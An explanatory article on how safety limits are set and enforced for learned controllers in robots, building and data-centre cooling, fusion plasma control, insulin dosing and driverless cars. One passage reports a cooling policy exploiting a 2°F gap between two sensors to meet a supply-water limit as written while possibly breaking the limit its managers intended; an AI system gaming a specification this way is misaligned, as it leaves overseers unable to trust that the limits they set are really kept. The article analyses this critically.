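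The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adopted these limits unchanged. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the revision with the 2011 edition. The force-limiting method is now binding, and the installer must measure the forces and pressures of actual contact and protect the safety settings against unauthorised changes. But the standard excludes medical robots, household robots (including humanoids) and service robots that deal with the public.

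A controller can't use a force limit directly, since by the time it measures the force the blow has landed. Zanella and colleagues show how to turn the limit into a speed. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the soft tissue. On impact the spring compresses until both masses move together. The energy it has absorbed by then is ½μv², where

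μ = (robot mass × body-part mass) / (robot mass + body-part mass)

A spring of stiffness s under a force F stores F²/(2s). Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

v = F / √(μ·s)

In a made-up case, the robot and the body part each have an effective mass of 4 kg, the tissue has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, and the limit for a brief blow is 100 newtons. Then μ is 2 kg and the cap is 0.5 m/s. If the body part is a hand lying on a table, it can't recoil, so μ rises to the robot's full 4 kg. The limit for a squeeze is 50 newtons, and with both changes the cap drops to 0.18 m/s.

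Zanella and colleagues calculated such caps for a Franka Panda, a light research arm. If sensors can detect which part of the body the arm might hit and confirm that this part won't be trapped, the arm can move at an average of 2.2 m/s near hands, 1.5 m/s near the chest and 0.22 m/s near the face. Most factory installations lack these sensors, so operators have to assume a trapped face at all times. That assumption and the standard's rough estimate of the robot's mass together lower the cap to 0.10 m/s everywhere.

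A lower speed can greatly lengthen the cycle. Ignoring acceleration, a one-metre movement takes about two-thirds of a second at the chest speed and ten seconds at 0.10 m/s. If gripping and fastening take another five seconds, the cycle grows from under six seconds to fifteen.

Even with that caution, the formula isn't safe in every case. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's calculation for a squeeze still treats the body part as free to recoil, so it gives too high a speed when the body part is trapped. The standard estimate of the robot's mass, the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, is also too low in some postures. A gripper with a narrow edge concentrates the force on a smaller area, so the safe speed depends on the tool as well as the arm.

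### A humanoid and an arm

On the real H1, Muraccioli and colleagues enforced limits that protect the robot itself: joint positions, joint speeds, motor torques and collisions between its limbs. They ran the policy alone and with each of two versions of the filter, for about a minute each time. One version keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's, and the other does the same for the accelerations.

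| Violations per second | Policy alone | Filter, closest torque | Filter, closest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version removed 92 percent of the violations, but nearly all of the improvement was in torque, which the software controls directly. Joint speed violations hardly decreased with that version and increased slightly with the other, though a minute of walking is too short to conclude much from the difference. In simulation, neither version had any violations.

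The discrepancy probably comes from the model the filter uses to predict how the robot will respond to a command. The manufacturer's description of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The team corrected it by hand and added software that uses the robot's motion to estimate any forces the model still doesn't account for. That estimate lags slightly, which matters most when a foot hits the ground.

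In the earlier example, if a model error makes the robot always move 0.1 m/s faster than the filter commands, it comes to rest 0.4 m from the person instead of 0.5 m. The overshoot is the speed error divided by k. Muraccioli and colleagues prove a bound of this form for joint speed. A larger k would shrink the overshoot but make the robot brake later and harder.

The filter did not measurably worsen the Kinova arm's performance in normal use. Over ten trips between two targets 20 cm apart, any extra deviation from its usual path stayed within half a millimetre. From the unfamiliar starting posture, the filtered arm did not reach the joint limit and kept running.

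The team tested the humanoid's performance only in simulation. Under the fast-walking command, the median run lasted 2.6 seconds without the filter and about 3 seconds with it. Every filtered run ended in a fall. The unfiltered runs were shorter because the test stopped them at the first serious violation. When the team let them continue, they lasted about as long as the filtered ones. So the filter kept the robot within its limits until it fell, but staying upright was not one of those limits, though it might matter most to someone standing beside the robot.

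### Bad readings and missing exits

A filter also depends on its sensors. If the robot in the example reads 1.2 m when the person is 1.0 m away, the filter will allow 0.7 m/s instead of 0.5, and its calculation will show no error. The entrepreneur Barak Or (2026) makes this point in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* with a warehouse robot that is moving at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop, including reaction time, braking and a margin. If a pallet blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, it should slow down, even if its map shows an empty aisle. A barrier filter will make it do so only if h accounts for uncertainty about the map.

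The filter also needs at least one safe action to choose from. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s from a metre away. The rule requires the robot to back off at 0.3 m/s or more, so if there is a wall behind it, no permitted command exists. Muraccioli and colleagues encountered this problem on simulated rough ground, at a rate of about 5 percent with the torque version and 11 percent with the acceleration version. As emergency responses, they tried damping the joints until a solution reappeared and returning to the policy's own commands with clamped torque. Survival times were about the same, and neither response guarantees safety as the filter does.

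A filter in this position can do worse than no filter. In Cao and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged robot, an unprotected policy broke its limits about 1,900 times during training, while one behind a barrier filter broke them about 17,500 times. The filter's optimisation problem often had no solution near the boundary. They say more tuning might have helped, so the result is a poor guide to barrier filters in general. The Simplex design had almost no violations on the same task, because its engineers had worked out in advance where the fallback could still keep the robot within its limits.

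### Limits that adapt to conditions

A fixed distance may be too small in dense traffic and needlessly large on an empty road. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) recalculates the limit at every step by dividing the remaining safety allowance by the number of steps left. Suppose a car may accumulate 10 units of risk over 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. If it has used 8 units by halfway, the shield then allows only 0.04 per step. Dense or fast-changing traffic lowers this limit further.

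In four simulated driving tasks, this shield cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The comparison was with no shield, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting. The gain was smaller in merging traffic with the most variation, where the rate was 0.020 with the shield and 0.025 without it.

A second study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), does include fixed limits. Its system forecasts traffic conditions and tightens the gap requirements before conditions worsen. It tightens them further if conditions seem likely to change faster than the policy can adapt. The results come from simulated merging under strong changes in traffic.

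| | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| Adaptive limits | 1.55 | 109.7 |

Fixed limits removed 97 percent of the violations and reduced reward by a third, or about 0.36 units for each violation avoided. Adapting the limits removed two-thirds of the remaining violations but reduced reward by about 3 units for each one. Whether avoiding these last few violations is worth giving up eight times as much reward for each depends on what they are, since a collision is more serious than a gap that is slightly too short. The simulator also gave the system direct information about how dense and aggressive the traffic was. A real car would have to infer that from its sensors, and Tomashevskiy says the safety argument holds only if detection and forecasting are accurate and there is a workable fallback.

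### Do filters make policies timid or careless?

The evidence is mixed on whether filters make machines too cautious to be useful. The merging car lost a third of its reward, and the factory arm moves at only 0.10 m/s. But the Kinova arm lost nothing measurable, and in Cao and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, the Simplex switch earned the best return of any method with no violations. The excess caution seems to come mostly from limits set for the worst case because the machine can't detect which case it is in. If so, better sensors would recover more speed than a better filter.

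The opposite worry is that a policy will come to rely on its filter, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warned about watchdogs. Cao and colleagues tested this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback controller always steered the cart to the centre of the track, while the policy's task was to hold it either at the centre or 10 or 20 cm away. When control switched abruptly between the policy and the fallback, the fallback intervened less often at first. But when their goals conflicted, the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, and the policy kept triggering the fallback. When a fallback replaces every unsafe action with the same safe one, different mistakes have the same result, so the policy can't learn which was closer to being right.

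Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

command sent = (1 − b) × policy's command + b × safe command

The safe controller's weight, b, rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its edge, where the safe controller has full control. The policy learns a sharpness setting along with its task, and this setting determines how early b rises. Halfway to the edge, b can be anywhere from nearly 0 to 0.38. The policy keeps learning during an intervention because its command still affects what happens.

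In simulation, AutoSafe had no violations on any of four tasks. On the cart-pole it earned a return of 477.7, against 478.6 for a policy with no protection, so the protection barely reduced the return. On a simulated quadrotor drone it earned 741, while the abrupt switch earned 17.5 and still had 50 violations. The team also trained a real cart-pole in three runs, using a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, to issue commands 50 times a second. The team reports that it operated safely while its performance improved and b declined. A cart-pole is much simpler than a humanoid, but this policy was learning on real hardware, unlike the H1's.

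Cao and colleagues take the decline in b as a sign that the policy depended less on the safe controller. They may be right, but b can also fall because a higher sharpness setting makes the safeguard step in later, and in their simulated cart-pole the setting did rise as the goals diverged. Counting how often the policy's commands, before blending, would have broken a limit would separate the two explanations. The same count would be useful for filters that engineers add after training, as on the H1. The H1's policy had no filter to rely on during training, but it also hasn't learned anything from the filter's corrections.

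## Who sets the limits in buildings, reactors and clinics?

A safety filter can only enforce limits that somebody has written down. In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, a team from Google and DeepMind, pointed out that system operators and product managers often assume safety limits without specifying them. Old logs are little help, because violations are rare and so the logs contain few examples of what to avoid. Many owners are also unclear about what they want to optimise, and once a policy improves one measure, they discover others that it must not make worse.

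One approach is to train a single policy for a range of limits, so that the operator can compare the results and choose a limit. That is probably easier than setting one in advance, but somebody still has to decide which harms to count.

### What the building managers knew

Luo and colleagues ran their cooling trials with Trane Technologies, a company that supplies building-control systems. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings. The other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

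The facility managers had never had to write formal limits before, and they worked out the 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings in long discussions with Trane and the developers. Some were simple, such as a range of 40 to 52°F for each chiller's temperature setpoint. Others were conditional. The most complicated one the team quotes caps a temperature at three degrees above a target that changes with another reading, or at a separate ceiling if that is lower. For example, if the target falls steadily from 48°F on a 50°F day to 42°F on an 80°F day, it is 45°F on a 65°F day, so the limit is 48°F unless the ceiling is lower. Several of the numbers in such a formula could change over time.

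To protect the machines, another limit barred a chiller from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The policy would have had to predict two hours ahead whether the load could be met with one fewer chiller, while its other decisions needed forecasts of only 5 to 15 minutes. The team instead set the number of chillers with hand-written rules based on expert advice and past data, so the learned model did not control that part of the tradeoff between energy and safety.

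### From a written limit to an enforced one

Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action limits. Ten neural networks, which had learned from the same data but from different random starting points, then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on the limited readings over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, the software kept a combination only if

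average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

The spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and the team set α to 1.

Suppose the supply water may not exceed 45°F and the networks predict an average of 44.6°F for some combination of settings. A spread of 0.3°F raises the adjusted prediction to 44.9°F, so the software keeps the combination. A spread of 0.6°F raises it to 45.2°F, so the software discards the combination. The more the networks' predictions vary, the further below the limit their average has to be.

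The software usually chose the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding an allowance for uncertainty. On about 5 percent of steps, it tried an uncertain but promising combination instead, to collect more varied data. A companion paper, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), reports that developers have to negotiate the exploration schedule with the facility, which often wants the policy to stop exploring and start saving sooner.

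The managers chose the limits, but the developers chose α, which affects how strict a limit is in practice. With α at 2, the software would reject even the combination with the smaller spread, though nobody had changed the written limit. An α of 1 also does not correspond to a known chance of violation, because the spread measures disagreement among ten networks, and networks that learn from the same poor data can agree on a wrong answer.

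### Limits that were too tight

The conflicts that left the policy with no valid setting were easy to notice. Problems were harder to notice when the policy still had choices, but worse ones than the old controller had. The team regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and several times found that the old controller had used settings that the policy would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them.

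The settings the old controller used are good evidence of what a building can tolerate, but they are not conclusive. A fixed set of rules may use a setting only occasionally, while a learned policy that saves energy with that setting will use it whenever it can. Harm that was negligible when the setting was rarely used may become significant when it is used often.

One of the limits depended on which sensor was used. The supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, measured by a sensor in the main supply line. Each chiller regulated its own output with a separate sensor that read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the main sensor read as 43°F. The policy learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F.

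Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement the policy discovered, and the policy did keep to the limit as written. Whether it kept to the limit the managers intended depends on which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read too high, the old setpoint had been wasting energy on water 2°F colder than necessary. If the main sensor read too low, the water was really at 47°F. The policy could not tell which sensor was wrong, so someone would have had to check both against a reliable thermometer.

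### Handing back control and measuring the savings

The old controller ran the plant by default. The policy could act only after an operator on Trane's side switched it on, and the building's software could still alter an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. The old controller took over again automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce any settings. Either the developers or Trane could also switch the policy off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, but only Trane could then switch it back on.

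Each trial lasted three months, and the two controllers ran on alternate days. The team dropped the first two hours of data after every handover, so that one controller's decisions would not count towards the other's results. They then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared only hours in the same group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group. The savings of 9 and 13 percent come from this comparison.

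This is a strong design for a field trial, because both controllers ran under much the same weather and weekly routine. The baseline was also strong, since engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials began. Savings were largest in cool weather at low load. When it was hot and the building was busy, the equipment ran close to full capacity, which left the policy fewer options, so savings should be smaller in a building that spends most of the year in that state.

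The policy kept its sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did, so the energy savings apparently did not come from breaking more limits. The rates are hard to interpret because some of the violations were of limits that the team later corrected.

### Server rooms

Data centres need less negotiation over temperature because the industry has customary limits. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) followed standard practice by requiring the cold aisle, the corridor from which servers draw their air, to stay below 25°C. After consulting the site's engineers, they also limited the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit.

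The policy was trained entirely on 15 to 20 months of operating records from two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. It sets the fan speed and the water-valve opening of each cooling unit. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10 percent slower saves about 27 percent of its power. The policy learned to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider.

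Unlike the cooling policy of Luo and colleagues, this one handled the temperature limit through a penalty in its reward. For each sensor in the cold aisle the penalty is a fixed weight times

ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in °C. The formula gives 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C, so the penalty starts to grow before the air reaches the limit and then rises by roughly one unit per degree.

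The team set each weight to one divided by the average size of its term in the historical data. This gave all the terms a similar scale, and nobody had to decide how much a degree of overheating should count. The method is convenient, but it makes the weight on overheating depend on how cautiously people ran the room in the past. A room that had always been cold would have a tiny average penalty and therefore a very large weight. On a small test rig, multiplying the weight by 5 or 10 made little difference. The temperature stayed within its limit, and cooling used between 26 and 31 percent as much energy as the servers. The runs lasted only six hours, but they suggest that the exact weight was not critical there.

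The data centre's operator decided how many cooling units the policy could run. At first the operator allowed four in each room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. After good results, it allowed six, and finally all ten or eleven. Savings were 14 to 18 percent with four units, 16 percent with six, and 20 to 21 percent with all. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, the team recorded no violation of any safety or operating limit.

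The conventional controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25°C in a two-week comparison, so the policy matched their safety record but did not improve on it. The larger savings come from comparing a few days in autumn with two days in May when the servers had a similar load, which is weaker evidence than alternating days. They also apply only to the cooling units inside the rooms. With the policy in full control, these units' energy use fell from 4.4 to 3.4 percent of the servers' energy use in one room and from 6.0 to 4.9 percent in the other, a saving of about one percent of the servers' energy use. Opening the valves wider could have shifted some of the work to the chillers and pumps upstream, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the water temperature or the pump speed.

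The operator would not accept any violation in the working rooms, so the team compared its policy with other methods on the test rig, which had 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two other learning methods reduced energy use but let the cold aisle get too warm. The team's policy stayed within the limit at low, medium and high load.

A penalty may give less protection where the limit is harder to meet. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a method that first learns by imitation and then corrects the policy's actions before they take effect. This method led to far fewer thermal violations than reward penalties did, and still saved substantial power. The review also covers a method that measures compliance rack by rack instead of assuming the whole room has one temperature. A room's average can be within the limit while one rack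 overheats, so whoever places the sensors helps set the limit.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a deployment in which Meta set the limits and also owned the building and the servers. Most of its data centres at the time were cooled with outside air, which had to enter the server area at 65 to 85°F and 13 to 80 percent relative humidity. Within this fixed range, a policy trained in a physics simulator adjusted how much air the fans supplied. Since 2021 the policy had directly controlled airflow in a pilot region, where it cut fan energy by an average of 20 percent and water use by 4 percent. Meta reports that temperatures never went out of specification and that it was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

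These figures are smaller than the best-known one in the field, a 40 percent cut in Google's cooling energy that two Google engineers reported in 2016. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised that claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

### A threshold for plasma

In fusion research, the people who built the policy also chose its limit, and they tested several values. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma. Higher plasma pressure yields more fusion power but can also cause a tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break. The plasma then loses energy and often collapses, which physicists call a disruption. Even a few disruptions could permanently damage parts of ITER, the large international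 tokamak now under construction.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, tested a policy on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A neural network trained on past experiments estimates how likely a tearing instability is 25 milliseconds ahead, as a score between 0 and 1. The policy controls the total power of the beams that heat the plasma and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its reward is

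pressure, if the score is below k

k − score, otherwise

Here k is the threshold the researchers chose, and pressure is normalised and was around 2 in these experiments. With k at 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2 and a score of 0.49 gets a reward of 2. If the score rises to 0.51, the reward drops to −0.01. Raising the pressure by 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the reward, so the reward favours staying below the threshold over raising the pressure.

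The team trained policies with three thresholds and ran one experiment, or discharge, with each.

| Threshold k | What the policy did | How the discharge ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Kept the score below 0.2 for the first 5 seconds | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then a disruption |
| 0.5 | Kept the score just below 0.5 | Lasted to the planned end, with pressure recovering |
| 0.7 | Raised pressure hardest in the first 3.5 seconds, after which the score stayed around 0.7 | Lasted to the planned end |

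The only disruption occurred under the strictest threshold. The network could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy tried to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at its permitted minimum. Engineers had set this minimum to keep the plasma from dropping out of a state in which it holds its heat well. Cautious policies often lower the power, so the policy with the strictest threshold kept reaching this minimum, which the team had not included in training.

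Seo and colleagues conclude that a plasma needs a well-chosen threshold to stay stable for long. Three discharges are too few to locate that threshold, and a policy trained with the minimum power in place might do better with a threshold of 0.2. The score is also uncertain. A 10 percent change in the measured electron temperature changed the score by about 10 percent on average, and the same change in electron density changed it by about 20 percent. A policy designed to keep the score just under 0.5 may therefore sometimes exceed that limit.

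The comparison with conventional control is encouraging. When a conventional controller aimed for a pressure of 2.3, the plasma became unstable at 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. When one aimed for 1.7, the plasma remained stable. It also remained stable under the learned policy with a threshold of 0.5, and the pressure summed over the discharge was higher than in the stable conventional run. In that session, all but one of the discharges before the learned policy took control ended in disruption. Afterwards only two did, the one with a threshold of 0.2 and one in which an unrelated fault cut the plasma current.

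Before the policy made any decisions, the researchers had already made another trade-off. They fixed the safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring, at about 3 to match ITER's planned conditions. Fusion gain is proportional to pressure divided by the square of this factor. Lowering the factor from 4, its value in an earlier DIII-D experiment, to 3 therefore raises the gain by 78 percent at the same pressure, but it also makes tearing more likely. The policy had to find the best balance within these conditions, which were chosen to be difficult.

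Later work at DIII-D moved some of the decision to the time between discharges. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses a heating plan before each discharge and uses the result to choose the next one. In a two-hour session, its plasmas remained stable for an average of 3,339 milliseconds. Of 61 similar past experiments, 47 had developed tearing instabilities, after an average of 2,424 milliseconds. That second average can include only the experiments that became unstable, so the comparison somewhat favors the new method. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) continues the research on the magnets.

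### Insulin and the medical consensus

Doctors who treat diabetes have agreed on limits that do not depend on any one hospital or developer. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much of it can push the level dangerously low within hours. Under international consensus targets published in 2019, most adults with diabetes should spend less than 4 percent of the time with blood sugar below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), and less than 1 percent below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). That is just under an hour a day below the higher level, including no more than about 14 minutes below the lower one.

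In a constrained Markov decision process, these targets are two costs with separate limits, and the more dangerous one has the tighter limit. Both limits apply to averages, so the 4% allowed over a fortnight, more than 13 hours, could in principle all fall within two bad nights, though the second target would allow only about 3 of those hours below 54.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to recommend insulin doses for hospital patients. They used the records of 12,981 patients to model how blood sugar responds to insulin, and the policy learned by interacting with this model. To keep the doses within a reasonable range, they also trained the policy to imitate clinicians' prescriptions.

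The policy had to pass several tests before it influenced anyone's treatment. For 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. Another panel compared the policy's plans with the treating doctors' plans for patients at a second hospital and preferred the policy's about 65 percent of the time. Endocrinologists then judged its recommendations at the bedside of 20 current patients.

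The team ran a treatment trial only after that, with 16 patients over five days. Doctors decided whether to follow each recommendation and adopted 90.2 percent. Between the first and last 24 hours, average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The share of time in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent. Time below 3.9 hardly changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, well under the consensus limit of 4 percent. No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

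Blood sugar therefore improved without a measurable increase in the main harm. But the trial had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from the regular meals and close attention patients get in hospital. The safety figures also reflect both the policy and the doctors, who turned down about one recommendation in ten. The results don't show how many of those recommendations would have caused low blood sugar.

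*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving many of the same researchers. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials, the trial compared a machine-learning system that recommends doses with senior endocrinologists at several hospitals. After five days, patients in the system's group had spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6 percent in the doctors' group. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 points in the doctors' favour to 8.0 in the system's, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. That standard concerned time in range, so a patient worried mainly about low blood sugar would need the separate figures on that.

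Other systems leave more decisions to the software. In an artificial pancreas, a controller automatically adjusts an insulin pump using readings from a glucose sensor. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a small crossover trial in which a neural network replaced the usual controller. Patients' glucose was below 70 milligrams per decilitre 1.9 percent of the time with the network and 1.8 percent with the usual controller, both within the consensus limit, and the network needed a sixth as much computation. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* mentions a randomised trial of a voice assistant that managed patients' long-acting insulin autonomously.

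### Who could overrule the policy

How much authority people kept over individual decisions depended largely on how fast those decisions came. The insulin policy worked with seven periods a day, which gave a doctor time to consider each recommendation. The cooling policies acted every five minutes, so nobody could reasonably approve every command, but operators could watch the plant and switch the policy off. At DIII-D the policy looked 25 milliseconds ahead, too short for a person to react, so the researchers had to set their limits in advance, through the threshold and the minimum beam power. Such limits have to be compatible from the start. When limits conflicted in the commercial buildings, the old controller took over and people could discuss the problem the next day, but the conflict at DIII-D ended in a disruption.

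The people who set the limits were not always the ones who would suffer from a violation. Meta would bear the loss if its own servers overheated. In the commercial building, the facility managers decided on behalf of the residents, the shoppers and the clinic's patients. Luo and colleagues describe long negotiations with the managers and Trane, but none with the people who used the building. That may be acceptable when the usual harm is a stuffy room, and the managers presumably hear complaints. The insulin trial had stricter rules. An ethics committee approved it and every patient gave written consent, although the doctors still decided the doses.

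The power to change a limit was just as unevenly distributed. The developers of the cooling policy helped relax limits that restricted its savings, although they needed Trane and the managers to agree. The fusion researchers could choose any threshold. The international consensus on low blood sugar is the most independent of these limits because no hospital or developer can rewrite it. But in the trial by Wang and colleagues, the doctors reviewing each dose were the ones who could intervene before a patient was harmed.

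## Who decides how safe a driverless car must be?

Driverless cars have no numerical safety limit like the 4 percent limit on low blood sugar. Regulators ask that a car drive at least as well as a careful person or pose no "unreasonable risk", and each company works out what that means in numbers. Waymo, the robotaxi service owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most about how it sets those numbers. It runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

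### What caution costs on the road

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Oncoming cars arrive at random, one every five seconds on average, and the waiting car goes when it sees a gap of at least T seconds. A standard formula from traffic engineering gives the average wait as

wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

where q is the number of oncoming cars per second, here 0.2. A car that accepts a six-second gap waits about 6 seconds. One that insists on ten seconds waits 22, and one that insists on fifteen waits 80. Each additional second of caution costs more than the last, and the drivers queuing behind pay for it along with the passenger. Some of them will start to squeeze past. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, records a respondent's warning that people may drive more aggressively around an over-cautious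 car.

A cooling plant can hand control back to its old controller, but a car with nobody at the wheel often has no better fallback than stopping. Stopping is the most cautious action, but whether it is safe depends on where the car stops. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 114 metres from 65 mph. If a driverless car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where approaching drivers first see it from 80 metres away, they can stop in time at 30 mph on a city street but not at 65 mph on a freeway.

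A stopped car can also do harm without anyone hitting it. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, has complained that driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews, who have no extra staff to move them. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA planned to meet developers about the problem. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their years in safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft to argue that preventing crashes and keeping riders safe are different disciplines. Crash statistics would not include a passenger stranded at night on an unfamiliar street, for example.

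So a cautious car trades a lower risk of some harms for a higher risk of others, as well as for slower trips.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a new configuration of hardware and software for a particular service. Waymo uses them to judge residual risk, the risk that remains after all the planned safety measures are in place. Four of them bear most directly on the balance between caution and progress.

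*Predicted collision risk* is an estimate of the new release's crash rate per million miles at each level of severity. Waymo combines real crashes and near misses from testing and past service with simulations of how those events might have gone differently. It compares the result with a crash rate for human drivers, adjusted to the same conditions. Reviewers also consider how confident they can be in the difference, whether the release does worse than its predecessors, and how it handles particular kinds of encounter.

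The *impeded progress* criterion limits excessive caution, since a release could otherwise improve its crash figures by not moving. It covers improper stops, slowing, and strandings (stops that end with staff retrieving the car). Waymo sets target rates for such events near fast roads, for delays to other vehicles, and for trips the car cannot finish. It also estimates how much these events add to the collision rate.

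For *rules of the road*, staff translate traffic law into testable requirements. A release must reach minimum scores on groups of scenarios, and its predicted rate of violating the rules Waymo prioritizes must compare well with a target. Reviewers then examine a sample of the events individually.

The *high-severity assessment* covers situations that could injure someone badly but may be too rare to show up in an average. Staff list the foreseeable ones and track how often they discover new ones, since a falling rate suggests fewer remain unknown. They also predict how the car would perform in these situations, both when it starts the conflict and when someone else does.

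The other eight cover engineering, testing and operations.

| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Analyses of faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and the fixes that follow |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start |
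| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with escalated bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with power to suspend all or part of it |

Waymo uses two human benchmarks for safety. It compares the car's predicted collision rate with rates derived from real drivers, some of them drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In collision avoidance testing, it compares the car with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already watching the conflict develop. The second benchmark is more demanding, but it applies only to the scenarios tested, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that ideal state and so their crash rate can't be calculated.

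### Who approves a release

Each method has an owner inside Waymo, who proposes targets and writes a report on every release. A Steering Committee of senior technical and managerial leaders reviews these reports, decides on its guidance about targets and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and then the release. Staff set or reconfirm the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to change them after the results are known.

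The Safety Board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage or shift miles between cities. A mileage cap is useful when the crash rate is uncertain. If engineers think a new release might cause anywhere from 0.5 to 2 injury crashes per million miles, a cap of one million miles limits the expected number to 2 even at the top of that range, compared with 20 at ten million miles.

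Everyone in this chain works for Waymo. A separate team writes the safety case, the structured argument that the process is sound, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias. This separation helps prevent wishful thinking within a project, but not if the whole company wants to expand.

Favarò and colleagues publish the criteria but not the numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks together. They say this can happen only after both have settled which measures to use for adding up residual risk, and that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single figure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a shorter account for the public, also says that the industry has not agreed on how to show that a car is ready.

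That is a good reason for not proposing a number that every company must meet, but a weaker one for withholding Waymo's own targets, which must exist because the Safety Board approves them before each review. Earlier Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of them. But an outsider who reads that a release met its target for strandings cannot tell whether the target was strict.

### Total harm and single events

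Favarò and colleagues want to judge a driverless car both by its overall injury rate and by how it behaves in particular situations. A hypothetical comparison shows why. Car A has ten injury crashes in ten million miles, spread over ordinary traffic. Car B has five over the same distance, but all of them involve wheelchair users at one type of crossing. B has the lower injury rate, even though it has a defect that endangers one group of people and that engineers could probably fix.

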